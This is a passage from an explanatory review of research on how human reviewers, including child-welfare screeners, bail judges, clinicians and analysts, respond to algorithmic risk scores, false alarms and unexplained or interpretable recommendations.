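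The researchers add that a high risk is a poor reason to investigate if the investigation won't change anything. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year. A team that passed over one of these children for a child with a lower score and a worrying new injury might be making good use of the county's time. Raghu and colleagues drew the same distinction between the risk in a case and the gain from having a person look at it.

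It is less certain that the number itself mattered. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that its appearance on the screen reminded reviewers to consider the family's history.

### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. It had no group in which the score alone decided, partly because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. A sceptic could therefore accept that the score helped the teams and still think they should always have followed it.

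Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the group whose teams had no access. Where those teams had made the same decision as the ranking, the child's real outcome stood. For children whom the teams had investigated but the ranking would have skipped, the researchers assumed that going without an investigation would have done no harm. For children whom the teams had skipped but the ranking would have picked, they took the child's actual harm, y, and subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation, R. The result could not fall below H, the level for a child with none of the relevant hospital visits:

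estimated harm = max(y − R, H)

The researchers then varied R, since nobody knows how much an investigation helps.

The assumption about skipped children favors the score, because some of them would presumably have suffered without a visit. Even so, the teams with access to the score did slightly better than this best case for any benefit below one standard deviation, and about as well for larger ones. Children who went into foster care during the trial differed from the rest by just under half a standard deviation. The teams' advantage was not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that using the score alone, even on a generous estimate, does not beat people using it. The paper makes the stronger claim that the combination would outperform automation.

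A more modest proposal is to make investigation compulsory for the highest scores, much as Allegheny did with its mandatory label. The case for this was strong when teams had no score, but when they could see it, the rule would have added investigations without preventing much more harm. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had no score and 0.1 above when they did. Teams that could see the score did not investigate more of the children with a score of 20, but they had apparently become better at telling which ones could safely be left alone. The estimate comes from a small group, and the improvement was significant only at the 10% level.

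These estimates apply to a deliberately narrow score. Grimon and Mills also ranked children by the harm they later suffered, which no real model could do. That ranking did better than the teams if investigations were very effective, so people might add less to a score with better information.

Both child-protection studies also estimate which families an algorithm would have chosen by itself. In Allegheny, workers using the tool investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the rest, and De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate that the score alone would have selected 66% and 51%. Grimon and Mills estimate that their score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did, without reducing harm any further. Grimon and Mills's estimate suggests that the teams lost little by departing from the score in these cases, though narrower gaps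 between groups do not by themselves prove that decisions were more accurate.

### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial do poorly in a similar comparison. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Judges often overrode its recommendations, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

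A judge might override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she prefers to release more or fewer people than it recommends. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one even if she is worse at predicting it, simply because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they compare the misconduct rate among her 80 with the rate among the 80 who have the lowest scores:

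effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive result means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct.

But some of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores are people she detained, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Because cases are assigned almost at random, judges have similar defendants and their results can be compared. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, one judge releases 70% and sees a misconduct rate of 10%, another releases 80% and sees 11%, and a third releases 90% and sees 12%. The trend suggests a rate of about 13% if everyone with a low score went free. The researchers extended such trends for a range of score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate. The method depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges.

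On this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) reports the same 90% figure.

The judges' decisions are hard to defend as the pursuit of some goal other than low misconduct, because the law allows them to consider only what bears on the risk of misconduct. They might still have accepted some extra misconduct for the sake of racial fairness. But the judges who were less accurate than the algorithm also produced a larger gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. The better judges generally improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

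#### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were similar to the other judges in experience, demographics and political affiliation, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates alone could not have identified them.

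The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm did not have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the information on file. If a judge relies only on that information, this imitation should do about as well as she does. The better judges clearly outperformed their imitations, which suggests that they had picked up something relevant that was not in the file. The other judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they added to the recorded facts made their decisions less accurate.

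Unrelated cases influenced some of the judges' decisions. Judges occasionally heard a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Afterwards, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other defendants whose recorded risk was low, although there was no sign that those defendants had become more dangerous. The better judges largely ignored such events.

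### When an override helps

The findings of the child-protection studies and the bail study conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Grimon and Mills mainly compared reviewers who had a score with reviewers who did not, while Angelova and colleagues compared reviewers who had a score with the score alone. Suppose misconduct would be 18% with judges working alone, 16% with judges using the algorithm, and 14% with the algorithm alone. The first comparison would show that the tool helped, and the second would show that the judges' overrides did harm. Only the estimates for the Colorado score working alone directly address the question Angelova and colleagues asked, and those estimates depend on assumptions about how much an investigation helps.

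Even so, the call workers and Colorado teams had an advantage because they knew what the caller had alleged that day, which the models did not use. An allegation of a fresh injury is specific to the child and plainly relevant to whether someone should visit. Grimon and Mills report that the county deliberately kept the score's inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their own knowledge still mattered. Workers knew which information went into the score, so they had some idea of what they could add.

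Extra information helps a reviewer only if it predicts the outcome and the reviewer gives it about the right weight. Bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly. The restaurant inspectors who kept to their own picks knew their wards well, but still seem to have chosen cleaner restaurants than the algorithms did. An organisation could check its reviewers as Angelova and colleagues did, by modelling each reviewer's decisions from the case file and seeing whether the reviewer does better than the model. It would first have to solve the selective labels problem, for example by assigning cases to reviewers at random.

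Overrides can also help when the score predicts something other than what the decision is meant to achieve. The Colorado score estimated the chance of removal from home, but the teams had to decide where a visit would help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on shops where managers improved on an automatic ordering system by accounting for stock-handling costs, which the system left out. Bail judges had much less room to improve on the algorithm in this way, because it predicted the same misconduct that the law required them to prevent.

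Angelova and colleagues mention hiring research in which the managers who overrode a test most often ended up with worse recruits. But pressure to follow an algorithm does not reliably improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, shortly before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct hardly changed.

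## How do false alarms change the way reviewers respond?

A reviewer who has opened twenty flags and found nothing doesn't expect to find much in the twenty-first. She may well be right, because when harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, even from an accurate detector.

### Why an accurate detector is often wrong

Take 10,000 cases, of which 1% are harmful, and software that flags 90% of the harmful cases and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful cases and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags are real, a precision of 15.4%. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that the software flags) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags), then

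precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

| Version of the example | Flags | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 585 | 90 | 15.4% |
| The software catches every harmful case | 595 | 100 | 16.8% |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% | 189 | 90 | 47.6% |
| The base rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | about 509 | 9 | 1.8% |

Better detection barely changes the precision because harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. The last row uses the same software as the first, so a tool that worked well in a trial with many harmful cases can have much lower precision in ordinary use, where such cases are rare. The same arithmetic applies to abuse reports, scans and approval requests from AI agents.

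Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, noted that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have low precision. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examines an extreme case in which, over 11 months, a West African system gave 315 warnings of aircraft coming too close together. Experts classified 313 of them as false.

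### When a flag is worth opening

Low precision does not by itself make a flag worthless. If H is the harm that a reviewer averts by opening a real case, and c is the cost of one review, she should open a flag when

precision × H > c

At a precision of 15.4%, reviewing an alert is worthwhile if averting the harm is worth more than 6.5 reviews. At 47.6%, that threshold falls to about 2.1 reviews. Even the West African warnings, of which only two in 315 were real, would merit a glance, because averting a possible collision is surely worth more than 158 glances.

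Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a version of this rule for security teams. An analyst should escalate an alert if the probability of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as a wasted investigation, an alert is worth investigating once the probability of an attack exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst who investigates only when an attack seems more likely than not is setting the threshold far too high.

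Under the rule, a reviewer and her employer can reach different decisions about the same flag, because she does the work and the harm falls mostly on other people. Suppose that, in the example, the organisation considers preventing one harmful case worth 50 reviews. Opening all 585 flags would then be well worth the effort, since it would avert harm worth 4,500 reviews. But if catching a real case is worth only five reviews to the reviewer, the average flag is worth 0.154 × 5, or about 0.8 of a review, and she will sensibly leave it closed. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, the average flag would be worth 2.4 reviews to her and she would open it, even if her incentives and her opinion of the software stayed the same.

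These calculations treat all flags alike. A reviewer who can tell at a glance that some flags are more promising than others should apply the rule to each flag separately, and may be right to open some and ignore the rest.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when false alarms make people respond to true ones more slowly or not at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tried to measure it. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that required coordination and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, a habit known as probability matching. The rest adopted an all-or-none strategy.

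Probability matching fits the opening rule badly, because if the flags look alike, either all of them are worth opening or none are. In the example, a reviewer who matched would open about 15.4% of the 585 flags, or 90. If she chose them at random, only about 14 would be real, and she would miss the other 76 harmful cases the software had flagged. Matching is easier to defend if she can pick out the likelier flags, or if she has other work that suffers when she stops to check flags. The students had other work, and their alarms came in three levels of urgency.

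#### What happens while the alarm is silent

False alarms can also affect how people treat the cases without a flag. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (getting on with other things while it is silent). In principle, compliance and reliance should respond to different errors. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) explains that compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. In the example, 9,405 of the 9,415 unflagged cases are harmless, so a reviewer could mostly ignore the flags and still feel safe about nearly all the unflagged cases.

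People seem to find this separation difficult. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment in which 32 students steadied a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 main trials, the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure. One group watched the gauge unaided and another had a perfect alarm. A third group had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

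| Alarm | Average response time when a failure set off the alarm |
|---|---|
| None (equivalent trials) | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 seconds |
| Many misses | 0.37 seconds |

Students with many false alarms still acted on 93% of the true ones, but they apparently checked the gauge first. They were also less accurate at detecting failures than students who had no alarm. More surprisingly, they did worse at the joystick task even before any alarm sounded. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they seem to have kept looking. Misses did less harm. Students whose alarm missed most failures also watched the gauge, but they trusted the alarm when it sounded.

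Each group had only about eight students, and the false-alarm group heard an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials. Those students may have been looking at the gauge because they expected another alarm at any moment, a possibility Dixon and colleagues raise. Another possibility is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they reduce trust in the whole system more.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested this second explanation by making both kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. In the aided rounds, a red or green cue before each image indicated whether the digit was there, and students learned after every answer whether they had been right. For two of the groups, the green cues were correct 90% of the time, but the red cues were correct 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. The first group relied on the green cues, while the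 second made no use of them, even though they were equally accurate. Varying the accuracy of the green cues, by contrast, did not change how students responded to the red ones. Because every image had a cue and every error was revealed, the greater visibility of false alarms does not easily explain this asymmetry. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear a miss more than a false alarm, so any doubt about the system leads them to check for themselves.

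The checking did not pay, because students would have done better by simply following the cues.

If triage reviewers behave the same way, false flags take up staff time both when staff open them and when they recheck cases that the software correctly did not flag. The size of the effect could be quite different, though, because half of the trials in both experiments contained what the students were looking for, a far higher share than most reviewers see.

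### Controllers who kept responding

The cry-wolf effect does not always appear in real work. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 497 warnings of aircraft on conflicting paths, from five American control facilities. They found that 47% of the warnings were false. Yet controllers at the facilities with the most false alarms did not ignore more of the true ones or react to them later.

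A comparison of only five facilities could have missed a small effect, but the result is what the opening rule predicts. More than half of the warnings were true and a collision is catastrophic, so every warning was worth attention. The controllers also depended less on the warnings than the students did on their alarms. They had often seen the problem themselves and changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

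### Medication alerts that doctors override

Hospital staff can receive so many warnings, most of them useless, that they stop paying attention to them. This is usually called alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews research on sensors that patients wear on the ward. Of 48 studies that looked at the alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Some nurses ignored the alarms, and staff in some hospitals switched them off.

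The largest body of evidence concerns medication alerts, which warn a doctor as she prescribes that, for instance, the patient is allergic to the drug or the dose is too high for weak kidneys. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then checked patients' records and judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides to be justified, depending on the study.

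Much of that spread comes from the kind of alert. One outpatient study in the review covered several kinds at once:

| Subject of the alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that assessors thought appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

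Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but assessors judged nearly all the allergy overrides right and nearly all the kidney overrides wrong. As with the bail judges, override rates alone would not have shown this difference.

But the assessors' opinion is an unreliable standard. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary-care practices, also covers alerts about drug interactions. Its assessors approved of 68% of 496 overrides, even though the researchers sampled them from the doctors who overrode most. The assessors in the table approved of 12%. The alerts may have been different, but the assessors may also have had different ideas of a good reason. Doctors commonly said that they would monitor the patient, which a strict assessor might not accept as enough. Overrides of kidney alerts look poorly justified in more than one study. In *Understanding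 physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78% of these alerts, and assessors approved of only 29% of the 289 overrides they examined.

Harm to patients would be a better test than an assessor's approval, but only five of the 23 studies in the review looked for such harm. All five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

#### A department where 93% of alerts were irrelevant

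It is hard to judge doctors' responses to alerts when precision is very low, as it was in one Seoul emergency department. The software there displays medication warnings beside an order, and doctors can carry on without responding. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse check 382 of these alerts against the patients' records. Only 28 (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the assessors considered 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate.

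This result is weak evidence of good judgment, because a doctor who ignored every alert without reading it would have been right about the 354 irrelevant ones, or 92.7% of the total. It is more useful to compare how the doctors responded to relevant and irrelevant alerts. They heeded 13 of the 28 relevant alerts and at most 14 of the 354 irrelevant ones, so they were not ignoring alerts blindly, but they still overrode more than half of the relevant ones.

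The researchers drew their sample from 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode, so the department's alerts as a whole may be better than those in the sample. The assessors often disagreed before they settled on a verdict. They also judged an alert's relevance partly by whether it had helped the doctor, which could make the doctors look more discerning than they were.

The study also casts doubt on override rates taken from computer logs. The logs showed that doctors had overridden 200 of the 382 alerts, but the patients' records showed 355 overrides, because many doctors had cancelled an order after the alert and then placed it again within 48 hours.

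### Distrust or lack of time?

A reviewer may leave a flag unopened because she doubts it or because she has no time for it, as with the restaurant inspectors and their long lists. Being busy also changes which flags are worth opening, since c in the rule includes the value of whatever else she could do with the time.

If reviewers skip flags because they lack time, adding staff or matching the number of flags to staff capacity would help. Neither would give reviewers a reason to open flags they think are worthless. Fewer false alarms would help in both cases.

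The number of alerts must explain some overrides. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, reports 323 alerts for every 100 medicines doctors ordered for inpatients. Across inpatients and outpatients, doctors overrode 95% of alerts, and the records contain no reason for 37.7%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir cite interviews and surveys in which security analysts complain of too many alerts, of erratic quality, with too little context to judge them. Because the same analysts face both problems, we can't use their complaints to separate the effects of the number of alerts from those of their quality. Chowdhury and Tanvir's own experiment can't separate them either, since no analysts took part. They applied different escalation rules to recorded network traffic and found that escalating only alerts with a score of at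 least 70% let many more attacks through than their cost-based threshold. This suggests that overcautious analysts would miss attacks, but the researchers chose the 70% rule themselves to represent such analysts.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) came closer to separating the causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They followed 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York for three and a half years. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted around a fifth of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, a rate too low to fall much further, so the clearer results concern the reminders.

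Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was a further 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats of this kind. The researchers used them as a stand-in for false alarms, reasoning that a repeated reminder seldom tells a doctor anything new. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, which suggests that lack of time was not the main problem.

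Ancker and colleagues also checked whether clinicians became less responsive to a reminder over time. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline, but the researchers cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

These results suggest that useless alerts, rather than long hours, lead clinicians to accept fewer reminders, but they do not rule out time pressure. The number of patients a clinician sees in a year is a poor measure of how rushed she is at a particular visit, and a visit with six reminders leaves less time for each than a visit with two. Neither explanation fits the finding that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of the reminders.

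Doctors also report dismissing alerts for reasons other than distrust or a general lack of time. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some dismissed alerts because the timing was wrong. One had opened a patient's chart for a specific purpose and did not want to update the resuscitation plan just then. Others recognised an alert from its title or colour and closed it unread, often without feeling tired of alerts. A doctor who had made a mistake might start reading alerts again, then drift back into the habit of clicking through them when nothing further went wrong.

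Doctors continue to heed some alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings issued when a genetic test shows that a patient breaks down certain painkillers slowly. Doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 such alerts, and the rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024. They accepted 96% of the alerts for patients with no earlier use of this type of painkiller, but only 40% for patients who had taken one before, presumably without obvious harm. Emergency doctors accepted 96%, twice the rate in family and internal medicine.

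## Does hiding the reasons for a score make reviewers ignore it?

Medication alerts usually come with a reason, such as an allergy on the patient's record, and doctors often override them anyway. This casts some doubt on the popular explanation that reviewers ignore scores because nobody tells them how the software arrived at the number. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) describe the belief behind this explanation, which is that people may not trust a system whose decisions they do not understand, and so are unwilling to adopt it.

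This belief is hard to test as stated because "the reasons for a score" can mean several things, and a reviewer may need one but not another.

### Three kinds of information

Suppose a call worker sees a score of 17. She might want to know what information the model uses, why this family scored 17, or how often families with that score turn out to need help.

A reviewer who knows which inputs the model used can tell whether the score already reflects a fact in front of her. Suppose the score implies a 20% chance of harm, or odds of 1 to 4, and she learns that the father has a criminal record, which doubles the odds in families like this one. If the model did not use criminal records, the odds become 1 to 2 and the chance rises to 33%. If the model did use them, the chance is still 20%, and she would be counting the record twice if she raised it to 33%.

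The reasons for a score are the facts that raised or lowered it. A reviewer can check these against what she knows. If the score is high because of an uncle's convictions and she knows the uncle has moved abroad, she has grounds to discount it.

A reviewer can use the track record to judge how much weight such scores generally deserve and whether a flag is worth opening, but it does not help her recognise an exception.

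Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) make a similar distinction in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. A doctor may be unable to find out why a tool gave a specific result, or unable to evaluate the tool itself from its methods, training data and performance figures. An organisation can fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

### Guessing the score in Allegheny

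Allegheny County publishes documents about its screening tool online, but it deliberately told its hotline staff little about the model. The tool's designers and administrators feared that staff who understood it would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors there. Few could recall anyone telling them which facts the model used or how it weighted them. The screen showed only a number or the mandatory label.

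The staff took enough interest in the score to make a game of guessing it before they ran the tool, and they discussed surprising results across the office. To see how much one relative affected the score, a worker might run the tool without that person, then with them, and compare the results.

Much of what the workers inferred about the score was correct. They believed that repeated reports and younger victims raised it, and both do. They were only partly right that it rose with the number of people in a report, because it rises with the number of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators but falls with the number of children. Some workers thought that the allegation had little or no effect, although the model had used its broad type since 2018. One screener told the researchers that allegations made no difference, then added new ones to a case, reran it and saw the score go up.

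These beliefs affected decisions. Workers discounted a score when they thought parents in a custody dispute had inflated it by repeatedly reporting each other. In another case, workers overrode a high score that they attributed to the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers were supplying their own explanations for the scores, which they could only partly check.

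Secrecy also did not entirely prevent manipulation. One worker believed that the type of allegation affected the score, and was careful not to enter too many allegations if that might raise it unfairly. This was a mild form of bypass, based on a correct guess about the model.

Some workers trusted the tool less because they could not explain what it did. One supervisor reran the tool with no apparent change in the inputs and saw the score drop from 14 to 7. A screener compared using the tool to religious faith. Another thought she would pay more attention to the score if she knew more about how the tool calculated it.

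That remark supports the popular explanation, but she was predicting her own behaviour, and the researchers had no comparison group of workers with fuller information. They also saw the tool in use on only seven calls and in 14 supervisors' decisions. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that screeners' decisions moved closer to the predicted risk of removal after the county introduced the tool, so the score seems to have had some influence even though its workings were hidden.

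The hotline workers also resisted many of the wrong scores that the tool's glitch produced, even though they couldn't see the reasons for them, because they could look up the family's real history. Showing the reasons might have exposed the fault much sooner, though. A worker who could see five previous reports on a family, but read that its score was low because it had none, would have known at once that something was wrong with the tool.

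### Radiologists who worked out the reasons themselves

Lebovitz and colleagues followed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, who used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer, and estimate children's bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first opinions and came without explanations, which left them less certain.

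Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the results. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation practices, working to relate the tool's conclusion to their own and to reconcile the two when they differed. This took a lot of effort, and they were already overstretched. In the other two departments, radiologists either regularly ignored the tool or accepted its answer without much thought.

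All three groups received unexplained results, so the lack of explanation alone cannot account for the difference between them. It may lead reviewers to ignore a tool, but some reviewers in this study used unexplained results carefully and others accepted them uncritically. The departments also used different tools for different diagnoses, so the study can't show that interrogation was the only thing that set the lung radiologists apart.

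Explanations may not spare reviewers this effort. *Unlocking the black box* draws on 28 interviews with clinicians in Norway and Egypt about AI predictions that conflicted with their own judgement. It found that clinicians questioned the AI more when they received explanations. That could well improve a difficult diagnosis, but in a long queue it leaves less time for the next case.

### Flags that gave programmers nothing to fix

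Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) deployed an algorithm across Google to predict which parts of its code were likely to contain bugs. In *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, they report no identifiable change in what developers did.

A prediction that a file probably contains a bug does not identify a bug, so a programmer who believes it still has nothing specific to fix. This problem is more basic than opacity, and a full explanation of the file's high score would not necessarily have helped her. By contrast, a worker who sees a high score on a child-abuse report can send an investigator.

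On his blog, the programmer Boyter (2015) quotes one of the researchers, who recalled that developers had reviewed the output of the algorithm on which Google based its own, and that the algorithm had been fairly good at finding bad code. The researcher suggested that bug prediction might be more useful to other software, for instance to decide which tests to run first to find failures sooner. If he is right, developers could agree with a prediction and still have no use for it.

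*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) lists six reasons why engineers ignore tools that inspect code for faults without running it. One is that the engineer doesn't understand the warning. The others are that the tool is slow or doesn't fit into her work, that she cannot act on the warning, that false alarms have made her distrust the tool, that the bug could occur in theory but doesn't in practice, and that fixing it would cost too much. The list doesn't show how common each reason is, but an organisation might mistake any of the other five for a lack of explanation.

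### When staff overruled the algorithm they understood

The most direct challenge to the popular explanation is a field experiment at a fashion company, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022). Employees decided how many of each product to send to each store. When they felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from an algorithm they could not interpret than from one they could, and they made better decisions with it.

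Brown's MIT Sloan article *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Half of the decisions came with a recommendation from the simple algorithm, a weighted average of a product's sales over the previous three weeks. The other half came with a recommendation from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales plus information on promotions and holidays.

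An invented example shows why the simple algorithm was easier to argue with. Suppose a store sold 10, 10 and 40 bags in the last three weeks, and the weights are 20%, 30% and 50%. The recommendation is

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25

An employee who knows the formula can see that last week's 40 produced most of the 25. If she remembers a promotion that week, she will probably send fewer bags. With the machine-learning model, she would see only the final number and have no particular step to object to.

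In this example she might well be right, since the simple algorithm didn't account for promotions. But in the experiment, overruling it led on average to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue. DeStefano and colleagues interviewed ten of the decision makers, two developers and two managers to find out why. They concluded that people who could understand the algorithm's rules made up stories about where it had gone wrong and overestimated how well they understood the business. They call this overconfident troubleshooting.

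DeStefano and colleagues also found another cause, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. Respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, which gave some reassurance to employees who could not judge its advice for themselves. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the two causes combined. Employees might have accepted an opaque score much less often if it had come from an outside supplier and nobody in the office had tested it. The two algorithms also used different data. The researchers describe the algorithms' performance as similar, but an employee could reasonably have preferred the one that took holidays into account.

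Hotline workers in Allegheny were able to troubleshoot a model that nobody had explained to them, because they could see many of its inputs and rerun it with small changes. Their experience also suggests that reviewers come up with their own explanations for a score even when the formula is hidden, though hiding it may make those explanations less accurate.

A tool that staff understand can also work well. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a two-year study of one agency, Saxena and Guha (2023) describe a simple algorithm that was built around how caseworkers already made decisions and led to better outcomes for families. The agency had also invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly, so the algorithm's simplicity may explain only part of the improvement.

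### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Unlike the fashion experiment, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) varied what its 3,800 participants saw of a model and kept everything else the same. People who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

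In both the fashion company study and the laboratory study, understanding a model did not make people more willing to accept its advice. But the fashion employees corrected their simple algorithm too often, while the laboratory participants failed to correct theirs when it was badly wrong.

#### Reasons, outcomes and a second look

In their 2019 study *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a risk score. They recruited 1,156 people online to estimate the chance that real defendants, if released before trial, would miss court or be arrested again. Another 732 people estimated the chance that real borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each person read 40 short profiles and estimated the risk for each one from 0% to 100%, in ten-point steps.

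Some participants saw only the profile, and others also saw the model's score. A third group saw the score with a list of the facts that had pushed it notably up or down. A fourth made an estimate first, then saw the score and could revise. A fifth saw the score and learned the real outcome after each case. (In a sixth version, the form was already filled in with the score.) Green and Chen marked each estimate with

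1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect estimate earns 1.

| What people saw | Average mark, defendants | Average mark, borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Profile, then score, with a chance to revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Profile and score, then the outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
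| The model without a person | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The reasons made no significant difference to accuracy, compared with the score alone. Making an estimate first helped a little.

Showing people the outcomes made their estimates worse. After the first case, many began choosing 0% or 100%, apparently because every outcome they saw was either yes or no. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, for example, an estimate of 0% earns 0.70 on average, while an estimate of 30% earns 0.79. With defendants, the share of estimates that matched the risk score fell from 43% on the first case to an average of 26% on the rest.

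Green and Chen also asked whether people could tell how accurate the score was. People who had seen more accurate scores did not reliably rate the model more highly in any version of the task. But this was a hard test. Everyone used the same model, so its accuracy differed between participants only because they saw different cases, and most of them never learned the outcome of any case.

A more telling test is whether people relied on the score more when it was closer to the truth. They did so in only one of ten tests, when borrowers' scores came with reasons (p = 0.006). When defendants' scores came with reasons, people relied on the score less when it was closer to the truth. One favourable result out of ten is weak evidence that reasons help people tell good scores from bad ones.

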